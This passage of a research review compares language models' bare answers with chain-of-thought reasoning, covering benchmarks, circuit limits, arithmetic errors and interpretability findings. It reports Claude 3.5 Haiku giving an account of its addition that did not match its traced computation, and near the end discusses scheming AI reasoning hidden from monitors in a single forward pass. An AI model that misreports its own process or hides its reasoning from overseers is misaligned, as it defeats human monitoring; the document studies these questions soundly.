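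On these questions, models made more human-like mistakes when they gave bare answers than when they reasoned in writing. The answer 59 suggests the opposite, probably because the questions differ. "Half" and "60 days" suggest 30 to any person or model that has read a lot of ordinary text. Nothing in "1025 modulo 57" suggests a particular wrong answer, so a model's errors depend more on how it calculates.

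Examples also improved the models' quick answers. Before each question, the researchers gave GPT-3-davinci-003 questions of the same type with their solutions. Its score on the doubling questions rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples. On questions like the bat-and-ball problem, it needed 30 examples to go from 0% to 78%. Ten of Raoelison and De Neys's participants also improved, without any feedback. They began with wrong answers, worked out the solution while deliberating on one problem, and then usually gave correct first answers to later ones. Raoelison and De Neys stress that this was rare, since most participants never learned.

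These are historical results, and ChatGPT-4 had already reached 96%, which left the test almost no room to show differences between later models. New wording also protects only against a model that has memorized an answer word for word. The preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), shows how closely the new questions match the originals. In one original question, lily pads cover a lake in 48 days and the answer is 47. Subtracting one from the total also answers every doubling question in the new set, so a model that had learned this rule from published discussions of the lily pads could answer the bat question without working anything out. Asking when the cave was a quarter full would be a better check, because the rule would give 59 and the correct answer is 58.

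The commenter's claim that thinking would correct 59 assumes that a model can recognise a wrong answer. *Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023) tested this ability with 76 riddles that depend on a misleading assumption. People solved 38% of them and the ChatGPT-era models solved 58%. The study then offered a correct and an incorrect solution and asked which was right. People who had solved their riddle always chose correctly, and those who hadn't still did so 64% of the time. The models averaged 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that models can't always check what they can solve, but it doesn't refute the commenter, because the models are now old and checking that a remainder is smaller than 57 is much simpler than judging a riddle.

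### Seconds and tokens

People slow down when a problem is hard. A model that gives only an answer cannot do this in the same way, but a reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought, so its token count is a natural measure to compare with human response times.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that people took longer on problems for which a model produced a longer chain of thought. The pattern held across four kinds of reasoning, both between easier and harder problems within a task and between different tasks.

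Later work found similar matches on other tasks. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that the length of three leading models' reasoning predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. Question length could produce a false match, since people take more time to read a long question and models may write more in response to it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) adjusted for question length in a task that involved finding the best explanation for a set of facts. Length correlated strongly with human response time (r = 0.67), but after the adjustment, the token counts of the open model GPT-OSS-120B still correlated clearly with human times.

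People and models could put similar effort into a problem but solve it differently, just as two people could. Several researchers published objections to the comparison by de Varda and colleagues. In reply to one of them, de Varda and colleagues argued that the length of a chain of thought can reflect the effort of human thinking even if the chain doesn't faithfully record the model's reasoning. If so, token counts can show which problems are demanding without showing how people or models solve them.

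*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found that humans and all five reasoning models in the study took longer on harder problems. But on the same problem, the models used more tokens when they were wrong than when they were right, while people spent less time when they were wrong. People's failures therefore look more like giving up early, while the models' look more like struggling on without success. *Slower is not always better* also found that people who gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem were faster than those who got it right.

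The size of the reasoning budget may not matter much to this comparison. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the budget did not change how closely token counts followed the time people took. The study covers only two models, both from the GPT-OSS family, so other reasoning models may behave differently. Its findings also have little bearing on bare answers, which have no chain of thought to measure.

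Even when people give only an answer, the time they take can hint that they found the problem hard. In Raoelison and De Neys's first trial, people who fell for the trap took on average about 0.7 seconds longer to give their final answer than they did on a matching problem without a trap, although the gap varied widely and shrank with practice. Psychologists often read such delays as a sign of doubt. The closest equivalent in a model is the spread of its probabilities, such as GPT-4.1's near-even split between 59 and 58. Someone who reads only "59" cannot see that split.

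These studies concern how much effort a task demands, which is different from having a deadline. A deadline reduces the time a person has to think, but it doesn't reduce the number of layers a model uses.

### Claude says it carried the 1

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can make a two-step inference in a single forward pass. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside the two-step route. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore make a single forward pass sound simpler than it is when they argue that models have no internal way to deliberate, so tempting answers given without written reasoning must come from something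 like System 1.

How people reason is also unsettled. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model does. They offer this as an alternative explanation of the evidence for dual-process theory. Their theory assumes that each person has something like a language model in the brain, so it is not independent evidence that people and models reason alike.

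Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't settle the matter either. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had given 95 for 36 + 59 in a single word, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the earlier answer and found the same two paths, one for the rough size and one for the last digit. Claude's explanation left out both, although the graph is incomplete and can't rule out that carrying also took place.

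Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. Its explanation imitates training text in which people describe the method taught in school, and nothing in training ensured that the explanation would match the calculation.

People give mistaken accounts of their own thinking too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases cannot directly observe the process that produced their choice, so they give a cause that sounds plausible.

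A false explanation therefore doesn't by itself set Claude apart from people, but it is more surprising when explaining a sum than when explaining the choice of a pair of stockings. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by the school method has to remember the carried 1, so they can usually report it. Even people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong can often say that they subtracted $1.00 from $1.10.

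## Why do written steps raise scores, and on which tasks?

GPT-3-davinci-003 got more of Hagendorff and colleagues' trick questions right when it wrote out its algebra. Written steps can help with two kinds of problem. Some problems need more sequential steps than a model's layers can perform, so no training could make the model solve them in a single forward pass. Researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, that some problems are too long for any fixed number of layers. Other problems would fit in one pass, but the model has only learned to solve them in smaller pieces. This lack of a learned method probably explains more of the everyday failures, including GPT-4.1's answer of 59.

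### Five objects and a chain of swaps

Five objects, A to E, start in a row, and two of them swap places at each step. The table shows the row after each of four swaps.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 1 and 5 | E C D A B |

E is now first. The same four swaps in reverse order would put D first, so a model can't find the answer by counting how often each pair changed places. A model that writes out every row can work out each new one from the row above and one swap, while a model that gives only the answer has to combine all the swaps inside its layers.

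This can take fewer layers than there are swaps, because each layer works on every position in the text at once. One layer could combine the first two swaps and also the last two, and the next layer could join the results. If every layer worked like this, doubling the number of swaps would take only one more layer. But the model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list will need more than it has.

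In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of layered network behind today's language models, on sequences of such rearrangements. The models could solve the task with written steps, but without them they mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five objects. Because written steps also give a model more to learn from in training, the researchers gave other models the same intermediate results as training targets but made them answer in one pass. Those models did much worse than the ones that wrote the steps out.

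He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many rearrangements of five objects a model can track in one pass. The rearrangements came from a set of 60, and models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 in a row. Models that wrote out every intermediate result were right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate for guessing. Models that wrote out only some of the results also did no better than guessing.

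### What the proofs say about written steps

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute as the question gets longer, depending on how many steps it may write. In the table, n is the length of the question in tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which excludes long chains of swaps |
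| About log n (roughly 10 for 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed set of states can do, including chains of swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n |

The limit on answers without steps assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision. For chains of swaps, it also relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits. The proofs that more steps add ability use a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered network design. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

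Li and colleagues made a stricter assumption about precision, closer to real hardware, in which every number has a fixed number of bits and the model rounds after each addition. Under that assumption, a single pass can't even determine whether a long enough string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. But with T written steps, a transformer can simulate any logic circuit with T gates. It computes one gate per step and writes down the result so that later steps can use it.

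GPT-4.1's wrong answer to 1025 modulo 57 needs a different explanation. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that circuits of fixed depth can multiply and divide whole numbers, and finding a remainder then takes only one subtraction. A single pass through enough layers could therefore find the answer, 56, but GPT-4.1 may not have learned how. A study by He and colleagues found this kind of failure with another set of rearrangements. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these perfectly, but the models got only a quarter of the longest sequences right in one pass because training did not find the full solution.

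### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote out the digit and the carry for each column. They also asked a large model to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. With four examples in the prompt, it got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. The researchers already suspected that models struggled to answer directly partly because they have a fixed number of layers.

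Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got much larger gains without extra training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written in ordinary sentences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM from 18% to 57%. The previous best score was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that its developers had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check the answers.

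Wei and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. Dots add forward passes but contain no results for later passes to use. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either, so the gain didn't come only from the examples activating relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is itself difficult.

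Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left the examples out of the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the GSM8K score of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 10.4% to 40.7%. On a simpler version of the swapping task, with three objects, the score rose from 31.3%, about chance level, to 52.4%.

Some of the other gains in that study are less convincing. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, yet bare answers scored only 12.7%, far worse than guessing. The step-by-step prompt appeared to raise this to 54.8%. When the researchers asked for the answer in slightly different wording, bare answers scored 54.3% and reasoning lowered the score to 52.3%. The original wording had probably produced replies that the scoring program couldn't read as yes or no. The gain on GSM8K was almost the same with either wording.

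BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks from the same year, also shows how asking for an immediate answer can make tasks look harder. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater on any of its 23 tasks, and several leading models had also failed to do so when asked for direct answers. The tasks include working out dates and evaluating logical expressions. A later review of published results, described below, found that BIG-Bench Hard gained more from a chain of thought than any other dataset outside the review's mathematics, symbolic and logic categories.

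Wei and colleagues found that only models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable weights set in training, gained from writing steps. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Training has since removed that threshold. One of the reasoning models that He and colleagues tested has only 1.5 billion parameters. Without its chain of thought, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell by at least 52 percentage points.

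Models also now write steps without being asked, as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already did on reasoning problems by 2024. In early 2022, models usually answered a plain question without writing steps, so scores from the two periods may measure performance under different conditions even if the test's wording is the same.

### Mostly mathematics, symbols and logic

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested models both with a chain of thought and with direct answers. The table shows the average gain from writing steps.

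| Type of task | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| All others | 0.7 |

Published papers could exaggerate the gains, since researchers are more likely to report a method when it works. But Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were small or absent on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension. Most of the improvement came from carrying out calculations rather than setting them up.

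The models also gained nothing overall from written steps on MuSiQue, whose questions require them to combine several facts. One possible reason is that a model can combine a short chain of well-known facts in a single forward pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when Lindsey and colleagues traced its two-step inference from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Written steps also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

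An average score can hide these differences, as it does on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. As much as 95% of the gain from a chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. On the remaining questions, direct answers were almost as accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, Sprague and colleagues again found a benefit only in the mathematical parts.

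The gain from written steps therefore depends heavily on a benchmark's mix of questions. Suppose steps add 20 points on calculations and nothing on other questions. A test with 10% calculations would show a gain of 2 points, and one with 50% would show 10, although the model's abilities are the same. A small average gain on a broad test is also weak evidence of how accurately the model calculates without written steps.

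Even among calculations, the benefit depends on how many steps a problem takes. Wei and colleagues found little or no gain on problems that need a single operation. For text-davinci-002, the step-by-step prompt lowered the score from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, a set of easy word problems, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. These small losses might come from errors in the extra text or from trouble extracting the answer.

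Sprague and colleagues also note that a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, which makes the comparison uneven. A fairer test would give direct answers the same amount of computation, for example by asking the question in several ways and combining the replies. That might further shrink the 0.7-point gain on other tasks. It would be less likely to help with a long chain of swaps, because separate one-pass guesses can't do the steps in sequence, however many there are.

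### Taking the thinking away from a reasoning model

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made text-davinci-002 write dozens of tokens of reasoning instead of almost none. A reasoning model already writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, so the same sentence adds little. Turning off the model's thinking removes all of those tokens and the intermediate results they held.

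He and colleagues measured the loss in four open reasoning models. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the chain with filler, and made the model answer immediately. Scores on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition for school students, and 69 points on the 2025 problems.

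Between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 answers were still correct without the chain of thought, and the largest model kept the most correct answers. It could solve more problems in one pass than the smaller models, but it needed the chain of thought for about the same share of problems.

When the researchers also shuffled the sentences in each chain, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. By the time the model answers, it mostly needs to find the sentence that contains the result, so sentence order matters little.

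These losses probably overstate how much MATH-500 depends on sequential steps. The models had learned to answer after a real chain of thought, so being forced to answer after a block of filler was unfamiliar. Four ways of removing the chain gave results within 11 points of one another, so the choice of filler doesn't explain the losses. But nobody knows how many of these problems a model trained to answer in a single pass could solve.

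Another of the experiments suggests that a model can learn to do much less in one pass than would fit into it. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B their rearrangement task in words, describing an object that turns from one named orientation to another. Qwen3-32B got 62% of four-step questions right with its full chain of thought, but never more than 3% without one. The small four-layer model, trained only on the rearrangement task, could follow about 30 steps in one pass.

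### When thinking makes no difference or does harm

*SyntaxBench* (2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off, using tasks that involve individual characters, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where its score was already near the maximum. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with thinking off, at 89.9%, and thinking lowered its score on the palindrome task.

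According to *SyntaxBench*, a chain of thought creates more chances for error than it removes on nearly solved tasks, because it adds variation in the form of the output. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always thinks, scored over 99% on two of the tasks, and *SyntaxBench* counts this as a case where trained reasoning helps. But the scores don't show how much the thinking contributed, because there is no non-thinking version of the model to compare them with.

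On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, thinking helped models with questions about what a speaker means, where they have to reconsider a wrong literal reading. It hurt them on trick questions about the scope of a phrase or everyday physics, where further reasoning sometimes replaced a right first answer with a wrong one. By contrast, Bago and De Neys's participants seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one.

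Theory-of-mind questions ask what a person in a story knows or believes, such as where someone will look for keys that a friend moved while they were out. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often on these questions when they reasoned for longer. This could be because models write more when a question is too hard for them. But limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of the failures.

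The models often started from one of the answer options and looked for reasons to support it. They did better when the researchers had them work out an answer first and then match it to the options. So the loss came partly from how the models used their reasoning, and a different procedure could reduce the loss without turning thinking off.

Written steps can also lower accuracy when a model reasons instead of using its tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that could run code or search the web. With thinking off, it correctly ran code for a calculation, but with thinking on, it did the calculation in its chain of thought, got it wrong, and never ran the code. In another case, it reasoned that a document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases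 don't show how common the failures are.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that across many studies accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. This is consistent with the proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal, which concern what a transformer could compute if it made good use of every step. A real model can make a mistake at any step and carry it into later ones.

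### Asking the question twice

Some errors in bare answers come from the order of the text rather than the number of steps. A model can attend only to earlier text, so what it computes at "1025" in "1025 modulo 57" can't depend on the 57. If the prompt contains the question twice, the computation at the second "1025" can use the 57 from the first copy.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt, using models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families that they told not to reason. Repetition won 47 of 70 tests against the ordinary prompt and lost none. It didn't lengthen the replies, and they took no more time because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

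Repeating the prompt gives the model a better starting point for the same number of steps, so a bare-answer score from an ordinary prompt can underestimate what the model can do in a single pass. Repetition adds no layers or written results, so it can't extend a chain of swaps beyond what fits into one pass. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition made little or no difference when reasoning was turned on. That makes sense, because a chain of thought comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it from the first token.

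## When a bare answer is wrong, which ability has failed?

The prompt "What is 1025 modulo 57?" states the calculation, so GPT-4.1 only had to carry it out. In a word problem, a model must also work out which calculation to do. A wrong bare answer doesn't show whether the model misread the problem or miscalculated, and a test that marks only the final number counts both failures the same way.

### Setting up a problem and working it out

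In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured abstract formulation, which is turning a word problem into an expression, separately from arithmetic computation, which is evaluating that expression. In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the expression is 12 × (50/60) and the answer is $10. A model that set up 12 × 50 would have failed at formulation, while one that set up 12 × (50/60) but answered $12 would have failed at computation.

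The researchers tested each problem in four versions.

| Version | What the model receives | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The story with its numbers | 10 |
| Arithmetic computation | The expression 12 × (50/60) | 10 |
| Numerical abstraction | The story with its numbers | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic abstraction | The story with x dollars and y minutes | x × (y/60) |

The problems came from GSM8K, where each takes two to eight steps, and from SVAMP, where each takes one step and some include irrelevant numbers. The models were Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, the models made fewer errors on GSM8K when they had to write the expression than when they had to evaluate it. The next table shows the average gain from a chain of thought for the four largest models.

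| Version | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic computation | 58.7 |
| Numerical abstraction | 17.6 |
| Symbolic abstraction | 6.7 |

The paper's text also gives 62.8 as the gain for computation, but the results for the four models average 58.7. The small gain on symbolic problems came almost entirely from the two smaller models, which improved by 11 and 13 points. The 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models improved by just over 1 point each.

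On SVAMP, by contrast, even the small Llama models did well at evaluating expressions such as 5 − 3, and were often better at evaluating them than at writing them. Computation was therefore the weaker ability only when the problem took several steps, as expected from the limit on serial computation.

Another way to isolate computation is to give the model the whole plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100, and GPT-5 with thinking managed over 2,100.

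### What a score of 24% can hide

Suppose one model sets up 80% of problems correctly and calculates 30% of expressions correctly, while a second sets up 40% correctly and calculates 60% correctly. If the two abilities are independent, both models have a bare-answer score of 24% (0.8 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.6). With a perfect calculator, the first would score 80% and the second 40%, so the bare-answer score is a poor measure of how well either model understands the problems.

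Independence is a strong assumption. With the same 80% and 30%, the score could be as high as 30% if the model calculated correctly only on problems it had also set up correctly. It could be as low as 10% if the successes overlapped as little as possible. Long problems are probably harder both to set up and to calculate, which would push the score above 24%.

A model can also have two abilities but fail to combine them, which would lower its score. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) tested this by chaining pairs of GSM8K problems, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. If a model solves 90% of each set, multiplying the two rates predicts that it will solve 81% of the pairs. Most models did noticeably worse than predicted. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combined a common-sense step with a mathematical one and found that models got 51% of the combined tasks right,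 29 points below their results on the separate steps. The gap was as large for reasoning models.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked for problems that a model never solved as a whole, although it could solve each intermediate step separately in at least one of eight attempts. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the test set stayed unsolved even when the researchers supplied a list of the steps and their answers. Without the problems that a review flagged as grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%. The set is unrepresentative, because the researchers had chosen problems that one small model could solve in parts but not as a whole. Replies could run to 16,384 tokens, so these failures don't come from the limits of a single pass, but they show that a low score can have a cause other than poor formulation or poor computation.

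### The relation first, then the calculation

A model that can write 12 × (50/60) when asked for an expression might still reach its bare answers without forming that relation. Cheng and colleagues tested this by patching, mainly in Llama-3 8B, using simple problems with one operation.

Suppose one story leads to 5 + 3 = 8 and another to 11 − 7 = 4. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the first story into the run on the second, one layer at a time. The effect depended on the layer:

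- At layers 13 and 14, the copied state made 18 more likely. This is 11 + 7, so it carried the addition but not the numbers.
- From layer 15, the state also carried the numbers 5 and 3, and 8 became more likely.
- By layer 18, where the calculation takes place, the model almost always answered 8.

A version with letters gives stronger evidence, because the copied state contains no numbers that could influence the result. The researchers copied the state from a story about x − y into the run for 5 + 3. The model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 2, as if it had subtracted. This happened even when the two stories had unrelated wording. Cheng and colleagues call the process "abstract-then-compute", and they found the same order in two Qwen2.5 models.

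Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of problems with two operations, so the researchers left it out of the patching tests on those. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, by Qu and Gomes (2026), extends the analysis to longer problems and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. Across problems like this, Qu and Gomes found four stages at the position just before the answer:

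| By layer | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 22 of 80 | Names and other story details have faded, leaving the outline of the problem |
| 36 | The model has planned the operations |
| 40 | The numbers have entered the plan |
| 80 | The result is ready |

The evidence for these stages in bare answers comes from the minority of problems that the model got right. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers, Llama-3.3-70B scored 24.1% with bare answers and 95.0% with a chain of thought. Adding a necessary step to each problem cut the bare-answer score to 6.8%, but the chain-of-thought score fell only to 91.2%.

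Qu and Gomes also found a case in which planning fails. They added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, much like mentioning that five of the eggs were brown. The score fell from 24.1% to 14.0% with bare answers and from 95.0% to 78.0% with a chain of thought. Using patching, they traced these failures to the planning stage. When they switched off 297 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) linked to that stage, 91% of the failures they sampled involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% when they switched off the same number of random heads elsewhere.

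In one problem, a city is 42 miles across and fog spreads over 3 miles of it in 398 minutes, so covering the whole city takes 5,572 minutes. With random heads turned off, the model planned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads turned off, it answered 398. The researchers could tell what went wrong because the model had written out its reasoning both times.

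*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the internal states for word problems formed their own cluster in every layer, rather than moving between the regions for language and for bare equations. This counts against the simple account that a model translates the story into an equation and then solves it in a separate arithmetic region. It doesn't contradict the patching results, which concern when each piece of information affects the answer.

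### Does a correct expression show understanding?

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested were small and date from 2024, so the gap between formulation and computation may be a different size in current systems. When formulating problems without a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B got 45.7% of the symbolic expressions right and Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8%. Even with perfect arithmetic, the smaller model would therefore fail more than half of those problems.

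Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the symbolic expressions by comparing each with the correct one. Its grades matched the researchers' on 94% of 120 samples. In both disagreements that the researchers print, it marked a wrong expression as correct, such as 12y in place of (12/x) × y. Its instructions also include a pair of unequal expressions as an example of a match. If such errors were common, they would inflate the formulation scores. However, software checked the numerical expressions by evaluating them, and formulation scores were higher than computation scores there too.

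The comparison also favours formulation in a way that the grading can't correct. An expression such as (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 takes many tokens, while the answer, 18, is usually one or two. A model that writes an expression therefore gets more forward passes, and it can read what it has already written before choosing the next operation. The patching results help here because they show that the model forms the relation even when it outputs only a number, though Cheng and colleagues' evidence is clearest for problems with one operation.

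Writing the right expression may not require much understanding either. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a mathematics education review, argues that models have become excellent at solving word problems without making sense of them, as many students do. A pupil who sees "how many are left" and subtracts will often be right without picturing the situation. A model could likewise succeed at symbolic abstraction by recognising a familiar pattern of words, even though it can't succeed by recalling a memorised number.

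### How long additions go wrong

Addition problems with the numbers given leave nothing to formulate, so they show how computation fails. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most of the errors fell into two classes.

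In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. A model that treats the first number as 5555550 and adds correctly gets 5679006.

The other class is borderline carries, which the researchers call close carries, where a column adds up to 9, just too little to carry a 1, or to 10, just enough. A model that answers 39 to 10 + 19 has carried when it shouldn't, and one that answers 20 to 11 + 19 has failed to carry. The noisy-carry account of how models add predicts errors in exactly these cases.

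| Model | Errors in these two classes | More common class |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Borderline carries |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits, with any shorter group at the end, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, while Gemini, which seems to split numbers into single digits, usually shifted it by one.

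Borderline carries look more like independent accidents. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through a sum with n of them is:

(1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that p, the chance of an error at a borderline column, is 2%. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 15-digit sum has around three, and the model gets them all right 94% of the time (0.98³). A 75-digit sum has around 15, so the chance falls to 74% (0.98¹⁵), even though the model is just as good at each carry.

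Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries. They set p to match each model's overall error rate, then checked whether the first mistake came where independent errors would predict. The match was close for Gemma 3 27B and looser for others, several of which made fewer mistakes at the last borderline carry. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that models without thinking became more likely to err after earlier mistakes in the conversation. The findings are compatible because Bie and colleagues looked only at carries before the first mistake. But Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy declined over a long conversation even when all the earlier answers in it were correct, so a constant p can't describe every task.

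An earlier study, *Tokenization counts* (2024), compared sums by their total number of carries and found that accuracy hardly changed. But counting every carry could hide an effect that comes only from borderline ones. The study also found that when the answer was longer than the numbers being added, and the digits were grouped from the left, the model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

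It is unclear whether any of the errors in *AI-rithmetic* came from bare answers. Bie and colleagues refer to "frontier reasoning models" but don't report whether thinking was on or how many reasoning tokens the models used. The instruction "Write just the answer" controls only the visible reply. Google doesn't let users turn thinking off completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model may well have reasoned before answering. The results therefore show how these 2025 models add when a user asks for only the answer, which may differ from what they can compute in a single pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or miscopying the result.

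### When the single pass is the question

Some abilities can only be tested by stopping the model from writing out its steps. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, a LessWrong post by ryan_greenblatt, concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers would reject. A system that can reason well without writing anything down is harder to monitor, because nobody can read its reasoning. The post uses easy mathematics problems, answered immediately, as a proxy for this ability, and estimates how long a problem can take a person before a model's success rate drops to 50%. A score obtained with written steps wouldn't measure this ability, even if it better reflected the model's usefulness. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model first fails at formulating the problem or at computing the answer, since a hidden plan would need both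 abilities.

Researchers also need bare answers to test designs that are meant to reason internally. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studied Huginn, a model that runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. With 16 repetitions, each token passes through the equivalent of 68 layers. The researchers told the model to return only the final answer and gave it examples in that format. It got 19% of questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 right. If the model had written down 17 before doubling it, the score would not have measured what the repeated layers could do alone.

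## How much does the required output format cost?

Software that calls a language model usually needs the answer in a fixed format so that another program can read it. A common choice is JSON, a text format with labelled fields, such as {"answer": 56}. Requiring a format like this can leave a model's score unchanged or lower it by more than 50 percentage points. Most of the very large losses occur when the format leaves the model little or no room to reason before it answers. Researchers disagree about what causes the smaller losses.

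### From a request to a forced call

The simplest method is to describe the format in the prompt, but the model can ignore the description. JSON mode, a setting in some APIs, is meant to make the reply valid JSON but lets the model choose the fields. Constrained decoding can also enforce a schema, a template that lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call constrained decoding the dominant technology for producing structured output.

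Constrained decoding acts after each forward pass, when every token has a probability. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 100%:

p_new(token) = p(token) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

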